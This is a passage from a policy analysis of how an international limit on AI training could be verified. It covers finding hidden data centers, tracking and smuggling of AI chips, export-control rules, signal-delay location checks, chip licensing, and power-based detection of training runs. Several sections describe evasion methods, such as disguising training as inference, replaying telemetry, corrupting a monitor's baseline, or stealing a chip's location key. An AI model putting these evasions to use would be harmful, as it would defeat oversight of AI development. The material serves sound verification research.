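In October 2024, the developer Khazna announced a 100 MW data center in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, and said that work had begun. A free, low-resolution satellite image from the day before confirms this, showing disturbed earth and the outline of the site. In April 2025, Khazna said that the steel structures were complete, but an image from earlier that month shows unfinished foundations, and the visible steelwork was only nearing completion in August. Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures", but its schedule also slipped. It first promised a working site by the third quarter of 2025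 and later moved completion of an initial phase to December 2026.

The earliest image in the series, from May 2024, is perhaps more instructive for an inspector. It shows two fenced construction yards and some temporary storage units, so an analyst who found it before the announcement would have had no reason to connect the site with AI.

The other site is the first Colossus data center in Memphis, which has about 200,000 chips. Two substations there had published capacities of 8 and 150 MW. A third looked about as large as the bigger one, so the study inferred another 150 MW, and the utility's statements supported this. The cooling equipment gave a rougher estimate of 200 to 500 MW for a site with a published capacity of 300 MW. The study's author had worked on Epoch AI's catalog, so the Colossus case is not an independent test of the catalog's method.

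Colossus is also the closest thing to an enforcement case. In April 2025, photographs from a specially commissioned flight showed 35 gas turbines at the site. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the company had permits for 15. After public complaints it began removing the extra turbines, and a satellite image from October shows 12. Outsiders had caught the company exceeding a physical limit and could then check that it complied. However, the turbines were large and stood in the open, and the site's location was already known.

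Satellite images can also show whether a site is running. Epoch AI concluded that the first building at Huawei's Horinger data center was operating in June 2025, partly because some of its cooling fans showed the colored streaks that moving blades leave in such images. In March 2026, water vapor was visible above some of that building's cooling towers but not above those of another building, where a crane was still standing.

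Thermal cameras measure heat more directly. SatVu's *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion* (2026) describes satellite images with 3.5-meter pixels that show when chillers and substations come into use. SatVu sells these images to investors, so it has an interest in making them seem useful, but the method is physically sound. SynMax, another vendor, reports in *From Land Clearing to Thermal Signatures* that a 50 MW building in Vineland was not operating in March 2026, although its reported start date was October 2025. A warm roof shows that the equipment is on, but not whether it is training a model.

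### Finding a site nobody has reported

People searching for a secret data center would have no press release to start from. In November 2025, Epoch AI's data center catalog covered about 15% of the AI compute that chipmakers had delivered worldwide, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*. By December 3, 2026, Epoch AI put its coverage at 46%, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%.

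This is impressive progress for a nonprofit that relies mostly on public sources, but the percentage is a poor guide to how well a determined search would do. The group prioritizes the largest sites and leaves out most of those that opened before 2024. The 96 sites that Epoch AI listed in late November 2026 averaged 157 MW of computing equipment, so they provide little evidence about whether anyone could find a 10 MW site.

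Chips are easier to trace to an owner than to a building. Koopmanschap and Barten use a world total of 20.2 million AI chips and report that Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of them to the companies that owned them. Tracing is easier because ownership is highly concentrated. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute*.

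Of the other 4.5 million chips, Chinese owners held 1.12 million, and a mixture of smaller companies and unknown owners held 3.36 million. Epoch AI says in its *FAQ* that it has no definitive breakdown of this last category. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace much of the remainder, leaving about a million chips unaccounted for, which they treat as a rough upper limit on the size of a hidden cluster. That limit is too high to be reassuring, since a million H100s could finish a run of 10²⁷ FLOP in 29 days. However, one party is very unlikely to hold them all. Most are presumably in ordinary server rooms that no researcher has looked into, and tracking chips from the factory could reduce the number unaccounted for.

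Analysts can also find a data center without being able to tell who owns or uses its chips. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* describes a site in Inner Mongolia with 221 MW of computing equipment, equivalent to about 123,000 H100s. It describes the chips only as "possibly owned and used by ByteDance", the Chinese company behind TikTok.

The main evidence on how small a site satellites can reveal comes from a 2025 project by Joshua Clymer, who built a program to recognize data centers in satellite images. Koopmanschap and Barten report that the program recognized every site above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four smaller ones, which had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW. One of the two 0.5 MW sites was a university cluster. Koopmanschap and Barten do not give the number of larger sites or the size of the whole sample.

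Four sites are very few, and a program that could recognize half of all small data centers would still miss all four about one time in 16. The sample also contained nothing between 3.2 and 10 MW, so the real limit could be anywhere in that range. The result also doesn't show how often the program raised false alarms. If it wrongly flagged one ordinary building in a hundred, a search through a million buildings would produce 10,000 false leads.

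Recognizing a data center in a picture of the right building is much easier than finding that building in a whole country, which helps to explain an apparent disagreement between two sources. Koopmanschap and Barten write that satellites reliably detect sites above 10 MW. The Federation of American Scientists' study focuses on sites of at least 50 to 100 MW and warns that finding even one of those from scratch may not be feasible, because the buildings can look too generic. For a hostile country with few public records, the study's more cautious judgment seems right until somebody tests a full search.

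### Why the signals fade below 10 MW

A site with 10,000 H100s gives off about 10 MW of heat. Removing that much heat usually requires cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, which are economical only above about 5 to 10 MW. But the site needs only about 2,000 square meters of floor space, less than a third of a soccer field. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings larger than 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, compared with 3% of smaller ones, so a row of towers beside a building this small would be unusual.

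A site with 1,000 H100s produces only about 1 MW of heat, which air-cooled chillers like those in hospitals, hotels and mid-size offices can handle. A site with 100 H100s fits in a 12-meter container and needs only the type of air-conditioning unit that 43% of American commercial buildings have. Drones and aircraft take sharper pictures than satellites, but this doesn't help much when ordinary buildings have the same cooling equipment.

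Electricity use also stands out less as a data center gets smaller. A utility would notice a customer drawing a constant 10 MW, but it would have other customers like that. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centers above 10 MW worldwide, which is probably an undercount. Smelters, paper mills and chemical plants also run day and night, and US officials have identified 137 cryptocurrency mining sites in the United States. At 1 MW, similar customers include cold-storage warehouses and large supermarkets. At 100 kW, there are millions of comparable customers in the United States.

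The table below combines the judgments of Koopmanschap and Barten with the footprint formula. At 40% utilization, 10,000 H100s perform 4×10¹⁸ FLOP per second, so they need about 290 days to reach 10²⁶ FLOP. The other rows use the same 290 days.

| H100-equivalents | Approximate power | Run possible in 290 days | If nobody hides the site | If somebody hides it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | 10²⁷ FLOP | Detectable | Difficult to hide, but possible |
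| 10,000 | 10 MW | 10²⁶ FLOP | Mostly detectable | May well escape detection |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | 10²⁵ FLOP | Hard to tell from other buildings | Harder still |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | 10²⁴ FLOP | No distinctive outward sign | No distinctive outward sign |

A barely detectable site can therefore carry out a training run large enough to be covered by California's SB 53. An authority would have to find sites with about 1,000 H100s to enforce a ban at 10²⁵ FLOP, and sites with about 100 to enforce the 10²⁴ limit in the US–China coalition draft. Physical detection alone is not enough to enforce either limit.

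Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison of treaty proposals lists no method of finding hidden sites for two of the four that set numerical thresholds, Aguirre's and the one by Al Ramiah and colleagues. The omission is more serious in the second proposal because its limit is much lower, so a violator could exceed it with a far less conspicuous site.

The detection limit is a level of power draw, and newer chips do more arithmetic per watt, so larger training runs will stay below it over time. GB200 chips with the computing power of 10,000 H100s already draw less than 9 MW before cooling.

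Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their dividing line rests only on Clymer's analysis, which shows that sites of about 10,000 H100-equivalents can be detected but does not rule out detecting smaller ones. More effort might reveal smaller sites, and intelligence agencies may have methods that do not appear in open research. Their judgments about deliberate concealment are even less certain because they did not investigate it in depth.

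### What concealment changes

A hidden data center still needs power and cooling, but its owner has some choice about how to provide them. Scher and Thiergart's *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) points out that some aircraft carriers already have reactors that could power 100,000 H100s, so a state might secretly run a data center of that size without using the public grid.

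Koopmanschap and Barten consider it relatively straightforward to avoid grid monitoring at any scale by generating power on site. This keeps the data center's power use out of grid records, but the owner then has to hide a power plant. At Colossus, aerial photographs exposed the gas turbines. A small generator for a 1 MW site would attract much less attention.

Owners could also hide a whole data center underwater or underground. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) finds that an underwater data center with the equivalent of 100,000 H100s is technically feasible, though only under demanding conditions. Thermal cameras would probably miss it except in very shallow or calm water. Underwater microphones might do better if an agreement allowed inspectors to use them, and maintenance work might also reveal the site. Underground data centers are much easier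 to maintain, and their construction is easier to disguise as mining or civil engineering, but they may be easier to detect once finished.

A large site is easiest to detect during construction, when land is cleared, buildings go up and heavy equipment arrives over months or years. Afterward, little changes on the surface. The Federation of American Scientists makes the same point about ordinary data centers, and adds that old satellite images are easier to obtain than new ones. An authority that starts looking only when a treaty takes effect could therefore search archived images for unexplained construction. This would be less useful against a small site inside an existing building, since there might be no construction to see.

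### What people and money reveal

People can report a site that cameras would miss. Scher and Thiergart consider human intelligence highly feasible and think it could be in place within a year. Their category covers spies, whistleblowers, accidental leaks and interviews by international officials. Five of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare would protect whistleblowers. But a smaller site needs fewer workers, so fewer people could report it. Whistleblower protections would also do little for an engineer whose own government runs the secret site.

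Spending also leaves records, and the amount to hide grows roughly in proportion to the size of the site. At the earlier estimate of $55,000 per H100 including the building, a site with 100,000 H100s would cost about $5.5 billion and one with 10,000 about $550 million. Auditors, banks and suppliers would normally notice purchases this large, though a state could pay from a secret budget. A site with 100 H100s would cost $5.5 million, an ordinary expense for a medium-sized company.

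Commercial secrecy is easier to penetrate. Cleanview's *How we identified 500+ planned data centers* explains that American developers often work through obscure holding companies, such as Wildcat LLC, which belonged to Meta. Cleanview, which sells data on energy projects, still found more than 500 planned sites. This is encouraging for enforcement in the United States, where planning a data center creates many public records, but it is weak evidence about countries that publish few such records.

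Intelligence agencies could add intercepted messages and other secret sources. Watching a site's internet traffic would be of limited use, because the chips in a training run exchange most of their data inside the building. Sensors for vibration and noise have to be near the suspected site, so they can help confirm a suspicion but not search a country. It is hard to judge from public information how much agencies can do by combining their methods. *Additional research for Plan A*, which accompanies a proposed AI agreement, says that members of the team had different intuitions about covert projects and remain substantially uncertain.

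*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil et al., 2024) recommends combining several imperfect methods so that each covers the weaknesses of the others. If the methods fail independently, three that each miss 30% of hidden sites would together miss fewer than 3%. Against a careful adversary, though, the failures would probably coincide. An underground site with its own power supply could go undetected in both satellite images and grid records, and if the state also kept it out of the newspapers, analysts would lose their usual starting point.

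Human sources are the least likely to fail for the same reasons as other detection methods, because a worker who knows about the site can report it even if its cooling towers can't be seen from above. Workers also have time to come forward. The owner has to keep everyone quiet during construction and then throughout the run, which takes 290 days on H100s if it is at the edge of detection. A tip after the run ends is too late to enforce a ban, though the authority can still punish the owner and seize the chips.

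## Can AI chips be followed from factory to data center?

An authority that knew where every AI chip was would not have to search for hidden sites or wait for a worker to report them. Tracking chips looks feasible at the factory, because so few companies make them, but it becomes much harder after the first sale. The best evidence comes from the United States, which has tried since October 2022 to keep its most advanced AI chips out of China, but tens of thousands have probably got through.

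### The narrow points

Each of ASML's most advanced lithography machines is about the size of a bus and costs well over $100 million. The company ships only a few dozen a year, and its engineers have to service them, so an authority could keep a list of every machine and its location.

TSMC uses these machines to pattern silicon wafers. A standard wafer has room for about 60 processors the size of an H100's. Factories move wafers in carriers that hold 25, so one carrier could contain up to 1,500 processors, including defective ones. That many working H100s could complete 10²⁵ FLOP in a little over six months, but a factory would be unlikely to overlook a missing carrier.

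A bare processor is useless for AI until a packaging plant joins it to high-bandwidth memory, which comes from SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. TSMC also does much of this packaging. Each H100 contains five working stacks of memory, so the memory makers' delivery records can be used to check the packager's own production records. A plant that received five million stacks cannot have produced more than a million H100s.

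These counts are little help in identifying who ordered the chips. Allen (2025), in *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, reports that TSMC made more than two million processors for Huawei, which had ordered them through shell companies. TSMC could count the processors, but its records named the wrong customer.

American rules now require manufacturers to presume that certain advanced processors are restricted data-center chips unless they can show otherwise. In November 2026, the government narrowed the ways to overcome this presumption, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's guide, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The remaining ways depend partly on where the chip's designer has its headquarters.

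### What a registry would record

A chip registry is a database that records the owner and location of every AI chip. Each company that handled a chip would add an entry to the chip's record, and an inspector could compare the entries. The table shows what such a registry might contain and how a chip could still go untracked.

| Step | Entry in the registry | Way to escape |
|---|---|---|
| Fabrication | Wafers used, working processors, customer | A shell company places the order |
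| Packaging | Serial number, memory stacks used | The plant records good chips as defective |
| Server assembly | Which chips are in which server | Someone swaps or relabels the chips |
| Sale | Buyer, address, date of installation | The buyer secretly resells them |
| Use | Changes of owner or location | The owner moves them without reporting it |
| Disposal | Proof of destruction | The owner records working chips as scrap |

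The first two steps involve a few factories, while the later ones involve thousands of distributors, cloud companies and other buyers. Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* describes how employees used to guard a shipment by watching the production run and following the crates to their destination. That is too expensive for millions of chips, so a registry would need to check its entries for the later steps automatically.

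Even a perfect registry of new chips would not cover the roughly 20 million AI chips that had shipped by late 2025. Owners would have to declare those, and the authority would have to check the declarations against old sales records. Any chips left unaccounted for would make up a smaller share of the world's computing power each year. But under a fixed compute threshold, they would stay just as useful to a violator for as long as they worked.

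Consumer graphics cards are another gap. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a card for video games, has about a sixth of the H100's speed on 16-bit numbers. It also has much less memory and slower connections to other cards, so a large cluster of them is awkward to use for training. Still, 6,000 of them have the raw speed of about 1,000 H100s, and a registry that left out consumer cards would miss such a cluster. Including them would mean tracking millions of private buyers.

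Chinese production is the hardest gap to close from outside the country. The factories in Huawei's separate supply chain would have no reason to report to an American registry. A registry covering TSMC and the three memory makers would therefore include most current production, but it could miss a growing share in the future unless China took part.

### What export controls have achieved

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, decides which chips need an export license. Enforcing those rules is simpler than enforcing a limit on training, because BIS needs to know only who has the chips and where they are. But BIS cannot reliably know where chips end up after the first export, according to Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, who spoke to AI Frontiers for *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*

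*Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025) estimates that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median of 140,000. If all the chips were H100s working together, 140,000 could complete a training run of more than 4×10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days, and 10,000 could complete one of 3×10²⁵ FLOP. But the chips probably went to many buyers, so the total overstates what any one developer could do.

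Estimates of how many chips are smuggled vary widely because successful smuggling leaves few records. *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report from CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, says that chips are indisputably being diverted to China and other unauthorized countries, but that nobody knows exactly how many.

Individual cases give a better idea of how many chips one network can move. AI Frontiers cites a Bloomberg report that more than 8,000 AI chips, worth $300 million, went to Russia through an Indian pharmaceutical company in six months. Using one buyer in a third country was apparently enough to get them past the controls. If the chips were H100s, they could perform about 2.5×10²⁵ FLOP in 90 days.

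Prosecutors have caught some large operations. In December 2025 the US Justice Department announced that a Texas businessman and his company had pleaded guilty in a scheme to export at least $160 million of H100 and H200 chips. Workers in the network replaced Nvidia's labels with those of an invented brand. In March 2026 prosecutors in New York charged three people associated with the server maker Supermicro, including a co-founder, over the diversion of servers to China. They allege that the group set up dummy servers to deceive auditors. If so, counting servers is not a reliable check, and inspectors would need the chips inside to identify themselves.

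Prosecutors are also examining whether Megaspeed, a Singapore company that bought chips from Nvidia, helped smuggle Nvidia products to China, according to The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026). Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025) quotes a Reuters report that American officials secretly placed tracking devices in some high-risk shipments. This can expose a smuggling route, but officials have to suspect a shipment before it leaves, and a tracker in the packaging is useful only until someone unpacks the servers.

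BIS is small for this work. Congress gave it about $235 million for fiscal 2026, up from $191 million the year before, to cover all controlled exports, not only AI chips. That is little more than the cost of building one cluster for a 10²⁵ FLOP run, based on the figures in the footprint table. In 2023 a single BIS officer covered all of Southeast Asia and Australia. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* says scarce resources make a crackdown on smuggling almost impossible, and CSET's *Trump’s AI Chip Export Push Stymied by Bureaucratic Bottleneck* (2026) notes a Bloomberg article about staff shortages and slow licensing.

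Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) concludes that people will get around any single point of control, and that the grey market is growing faster than the agencies meant to contain it. The first claim seems right. But smugglers have so far faced an agency with few staff and no compulsory registry, so their success is weaker evidence against a system with a well-staffed agency and a compulsory registry. They also had willing buyers in China, whose government had no interest in stopping them, though that might change if China joined a treaty.

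### Renting chips abroad

A Chinese company can use a chip without smuggling it by renting time on a data center in another country and sending its work over the internet. In November 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that INF Tech, a Shanghai company, had arranged to use about 2,300 of Nvidia's GB200-generation chips in Indonesia. Together, the chips have roughly the computing power of 5,800 H100s.

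BIS already required a license to sell advanced chips to a company with Chinese headquarters, even if the chips went to its office in Singapore or Malaysia. Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits*, a law firm guide, dates this requirement to November 2023 and says that BIS reaffirmed it in May 2026. The requirement didn't cover renting chips in a foreign-owned data center, because the owner kept the chips.

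In *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced a rule meant to close this gap. The rule took effect on November 19, 2026. One part requires a license to send advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia or Brazil, which BIS considers more likely than most to be used for diversion. Companies with an American parent are exempt if the exporter meets reporting requirements.

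Another part of the rule covers data centers anywhere in the world. An exporter needs a license if it knows that a data center will supply a "significant" amount of computing to companies with headquarters in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. A data center that starts serving such customers after it receives the chips also needs a license. Data centers that served them before the rule appeared have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to obtain a license, or they risk losing future shipments.

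Morrison Foerster gives the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second by the bit length of each number. An H100 scores about 16,000, so the threshold equals about 750 H100s. At 40% utilization, a customer just below the threshold would need just over a year to reach 10²⁵ FLOP. INF Tech's reported arrangement would be seven or eight times the threshold.

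This threshold is low. Satellites can't reliably pick out a site with 750 H100s, so BIS will depend on the owners' records. The rule counts sites that share work over a network as one, so an owner can't avoid it simply by splitting 800 chips between two linked buildings. A customer might still rent from several unrelated companies, and BIS would have to combine those companies' records to notice.

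The rule also exempts recommendation systems, such as those that choose products for online shoppers. The chips' location and their owner's name would not show whether they were training a language model instead, so there needs to be a way to check what chips compute. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* makes the same point about location tracking in general, using the example of a chip in Singapore that might serve an American company or belong to a cluster controlled by an intermediary with ties to China.

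The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), a January rule on certain chip sales to China, already requires applicants to list remote users from China and seven other places. The list's reliability depends on how well the exporter checks its customers. The rule also requires an independent laboratory to check every shipment.

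The governments on the new list have not welcomed it. *Singapore defends status as a 'trusted business hub'* (Ang, 2026) reports that Singapore was asking US officials about the details and said it did not condone companies using their ties to Singapore to break other countries' laws. BIS needs Singapore's cooperation because its agents can't search buildings there on their own authority.

### Locating a chip by signal delay

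Location verification would let an authority check a registry without visiting every site. The most promising version relies on the fact that no signal travels faster than light:

1. A trusted server at a known location sends the chip a random number.
2. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside it and sends back the result.
3. The server checks the signature, which proves that the answer came from the holder of that key.
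4. The server measures how long the exchange took and calculates the greatest possible distance to the chip.

The calculation is simple:

maximum distance = round-trip time × signal speed ÷ 2

Light travels about 200 km per millisecond in ordinary optical fiber. If a chip answers a server in Singapore within 5 milliseconds, it is at most 500 km away, because the signal has to travel there and back. A cautious authority would use the speed of light in a vacuum, 300 km per millisecond, in case a cheater had a faster link than ordinary fiber, which raises the limit to 750 km. Hainan, in the far south of China, is about 2,000 km from Singapore, so the chip cannot be there.

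A slow reply is much weaker evidence of where a chip is. Internet traffic rarely takes the shortest path, and every millisecond the chip takes to sign its reply adds 150 km to the cautious estimate of its distance. A chip that takes 20 milliseconds to reply could be in China, or in Singapore on a congested network. Response times can therefore show that a chip is in a permitted location, but they can't prove that its owner has moved it to a forbidden one.

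An authority would have to place servers close to the data centers it wanted to check. Bangkok, for example, is only about 800 km from the Chinese border, so a server there would need an answer from a chip within about 5 milliseconds to show that the chip was not in China.

*Location Verification for AI Chips*, by the AI policy think tank IAPS, finds that the method is much less precise than GPS but harder to fake, and precise enough for export controls. It recommends combining the checks with a central registry and judges that a software-only version would be feasible and relatively cheap. CSET is slightly less optimistic about the cost, which it calls "feasible but non-trivial".

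The main security risk is theft of the key. If a smuggler could extract it from the chip, a small device in Singapore could use it to answer the server while the chip worked in China. A smuggler could also disconnect the chip. The authority would notice that it had stopped responding but would not know where it had gone, and would have to distinguish smuggled chips from those that were broken, in storage or behind a strict firewall.

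CSET expects location checks to give inspectors leads and raise smugglers' costs rather than settle cases. It recommends making one organization responsible for knowing where each chip should be, even after several changes of owner. To avoid conflicts of interest, an independent body certified by BIS would run the servers used for the checks. That body would learn a chip's rough distance from a server and nothing about the customer's work, which partly answers the objection that tracking amounts to surveillance. A foreign buyer may still object to an American agency knowing even that much.

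### Chips that need permission to run

Offline licensing goes further, because a smuggled chip would eventually stop working. In *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, Petrie (2024) proposes a version that a manufacturer could deliver as an update to firmware, the built-in software that controls a chip. The firmware would check for a current license digitally signed by the regulator. When the license expired, the firmware would disable the chip until its owner obtained another. The owner could load the license from a file, so the chip would never have to connect to the internet.

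The length of the license determines how much a thief could compute with stolen chips. Suppose somebody diverted 10,000 H100s just after their licenses had been renewed. Those chips could complete about 3×10²⁵ FLOP before they stopped if the licenses lasted 90 days, and about 2.4×10²⁴ if they lasted seven. Short licenses are safer, but they make it more likely that a delay at the regulator will stop honest owners' chips too.

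Petrie's design requires a chip that accepts only firmware signed by the manufacturer, refuses to return to an older version, and has protected memory for storing a record of the license. Public documents suggest that the H100 has all three features. A determined attacker could still tamper with the hardware, though Petrie expects this to require expensive equipment and to be difficult to repeat reliably on thousands of chips. A flaw in the firmware would be worse, because one successful attack could be copied to every chip of the same model.

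Nvidia objects to anything that could switch its chips off remotely, and argued in 2025 that "kill switches" and secret access would give hackers and hostile states a target. This is a serious objection to licensing, since anyone who stole the regulator's signing key could issue licenses to smugglers, and anyone who blocked renewals could shut down data centers that hospitals or banks relied on. The objection is much weaker against a location check, which requests a signature from the chip but cannot shut it down.

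*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes a more ambitious device. A second processor beside the AI chip would monitor the chip's use and could block work that broke an agreed rule, such as a limit on training compute. A secure enclosure would protect both from tampering. Anyone could inspect the design, so a buyer could check it for hidden functions, and the rules could be updated. An open design could address the surveillance objection better than a secret one, because the device could confirm that a rule had been kept without revealing the model or the data. But somebody has to decide who may change the rules, and the enclosure would have to withstand tampering by a government with physical possession of the chip.

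These ideas are at very different stages:

| Method | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Trackers in shipments | US officials have used them |
| Location by signal delay | Nvidia has built optional software |
| Offline licensing | Design; the H100 appears to have the necessary features |
| Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees | Design; would need new hardware |

Reuters reported on Nvidia's software for tracking its chips in December 2025. Data center owners choose whether to install it, so it can help an honest owner keep track of a fleet, but a smuggler would not install it.

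### The Chip Security Act

Congress may soon require some form of checking. Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. The Business Times reported on December 9, 2026, that the House had included it in its final version of the annual defense bill, which Congress was on track to pass within days.

The Chip Security Act would require a "chip security mechanism" on advanced chips that companies export, re-export or transfer within a foreign country. The text that a House committee approved in March 2026, quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), gives the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to impose the requirement and lets the department choose the mechanism. It could choose periodic audits instead of signal-delay checks, so the act could pass without any chip ever having to respond to a server.

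The text calls for "periodic" audits, but Rehman points out that an owner could prepare for these by moving chips back before the inspector arrives. The alleged use of dummy servers in the Supermicro case makes this a practical concern. Inspections need to be random or at very short notice, as they often are for nuclear sites.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, a trade group to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a sponsor of the act, says Nvidia's representatives privately told him that tracking is feasible, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster has nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not comment. Still, Nvidia has already built software that locates chips, so the claim that tracking is infeasible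 looks weak. It is more reasonable to doubt that tracking would work against a well-funded smuggler.

Manufacturers also fear losing customers. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, raises the question of whether such measures would damage trust in American technology. Some evidence suggests they could. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks in its H20 chip, citing American lawmakers' calls for tracking features. Nvidia denied that the chip allowed any hidden access.

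Foreign buyers might respond to tracking by making their own chips, which no American registry would cover. China is already trying to do so, but it is hard to tell how much tracking would add to the effort. *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Tang and Tran, 2026) finds that allowing sales of Nvidia's H200 to China did not appear to weaken the country's drive for its own AI chips. That suggests dropping the tracking requirement would not keep Chinese customers for long either. Buyers elsewhere have fewer alternatives, since Chinese factories can't yet supply the world.

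The act would leave a large part of the world's chips uncovered if it were used to enforce a limit on training runs. It applies to chips that go abroad, so it would not cover Colossus 2 or any other American data center whose chips stay in the country. It would cover a chip already in a foreign data center only if somebody re-exported or transferred the chip. An authority enforcing a worldwide limit would need the same checks on chips in the United States, where the owners are easier to find but have more influence over Congress.

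## Can an inspector tell what a known data center is computing?

The same chips can train models and serve customers, so even a perfect registry would not show what they were doing. An inspector with a power meter could probably tell that a large group of chips was training, unless the operator had made an effort to disguise it. The inspector would also need the developer's records, and a way to check them, to determine the size of the run or rule out a second run hidden behind legitimate work. Researchers have designed such checks, but nobody has built one for a full-size data center.

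### How training differs from inference

A step of training has three phases. In the forward pass, the model processes some examples. In the backward pass, the chips calculate how each of the model's weights should change, which takes about twice as much arithmetic as the forward pass. In the optimizer update, the chips apply those changes. Inference needs only forward passes, so it differs from training in network traffic, memory use and power.

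After each training step, the chips in a large run must combine the changes they have calculated, which moves a great deal of data between them. Inference can run with much less traffic, mainly incoming requests and outgoing answers. Training also needs more memory, because the chips must store the calculated changes and other working figures alongside the weights. *Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification*, a design from the verification technology company Lucid Computing, estimates that training needs six to ten times as much memory as inference for a model of the same size.

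Training and inference produce different patterns of power use. Chips draw more power while they calculate than while they exchange data, and in a large training run they all wait for the slowest one. The whole building's power use therefore rises and falls about once a second, as Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) explain in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*. Inference has no steady rhythm because the mix of requests changes from one step to the next.

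Reinforcement learning blurs the distinction between training and inference, because the model's attempts at tasks are inference and the chips update its weights in between. If a developer uses separate chips for the attempts, most of the chips in the run may never do a backward pass. Ansari warns that this distinction may stop being a reliable boundary for regulation. A law could count the attempts toward the size of a run, but an inspector would then need to know what the attempts were used for, since the arithmetic is the same as for a customer's request.

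### Reading the power supply

Nvidia's chips already report their power draw, temperature and memory use. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, recorded nine such readings once a second during 1,404 runs on nine types of chip. They used the recordings to build a program that recognizes training. It was right 98.2% of the time and wrongly flagged about 3% of other work as training.

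They then tested the program on 20 families of disguised training, such as training mixed with inference or made to look like cryptocurrency mining, each time without having shown it any examples from the family being tested. It caught at least 90% of the training in 15 of the 20 families, but only 43% in the hardest. The more basic weakness is that the operator controls the software that reports the readings. An operator could replay yesterday's readings, so the method needs hardware that prevents this.

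An inspector can avoid trusting the chip by clamping a sensor around its power cable. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) did this with one Nvidia H200 and 17 language models, and distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy. The optimizer update was the clearest sign of training, because it causes a brief dip in power.

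Their hardest disguise to detect was training only a small add-on to the model, a technique called low-rank adaptation (LoRA), between long stretches of decoy inference. Their program caught it 48 to 88% of the time, and at least 98% once they added a rule that looked for the dip. The four disguises they tested slowed training by 28 to 69%. It is a little worrying that the hardest one to detect resembles ordinary reinforcement learning, which also consists of a lot of inference and occasional updates.

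Inspectors could instead learn what permitted work looks like and investigate anything else. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* proposes recording a chip's power draw while an inspector reviews the code it is running, then checking later that the draw still matches. Kimpson (2026) tested this in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* and caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among inference on a single H200, typically within three seconds. The model was tiny by current standards, with 168 million parameters.

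The monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. At that rate, 100,000 chips would set off more than 11,000 false alarms an hour. An inspector would have to ignore isolated alarms and look for alarms from many chips at once, which a large run would produce.

The inspector sets the monitor's alarm threshold using a separate recording of permitted work, which was about 28 minutes long in Kimpson's study. Kimpson also found that adding 90 seconds of training to this recording made the monitor miss one kind of hidden training completely, without raising any alarms that would have revealed the problem. The inspector therefore has to be sure what the chip is doing during the recording, which is what the monitor was supposed to determine.

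One meter for a whole building would be much easier to install than 100,000 sensors. In simulations by Kimpson and colleagues, a meter taking only two readings a second detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs within five minutes, with false alarms in 1% of cases. The most effective disguise varied the amount of work in each training step to remove the regular rhythm. Runs disguised this way escaped detection for a whole day 13% of the time, but in small experiments the operator needed 93 to 267% more compute to train an equally good model.

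A company probably would not pay two or three times as much for a model for a small chance of hiding it, but a government might. The meter also detects training only when the chips work in step, and the evidence for this comes from a mathematical model of a data center. In a real one, batteries and power supplies could smooth out some of the rhythm before it reached the meter.

Even a perfect detector would only show that some chips were training. Most proposed limits would still allow small runs, so an inspector would also need to know which chips were working on the same model and for how long.

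### Checking a declared run

The most influential answer comes from Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, whose title refers to a language model from 2022. Shavit's system makes the developer account for whatever inspectors find on its chips:

1. **Log.** At random moments, firmware on each chip copies the part of the model's weights that is in its memory. The developer stores the copy. The chip keeps a hash, a short code calculated from the copy that would change if anyone altered it.
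2. **Declare.** For every run, the developer keeps a transcript containing the training data, the settings and regular checkpoints, which are saved copies of the whole model. It gives the inspectors hashes of the transcript.
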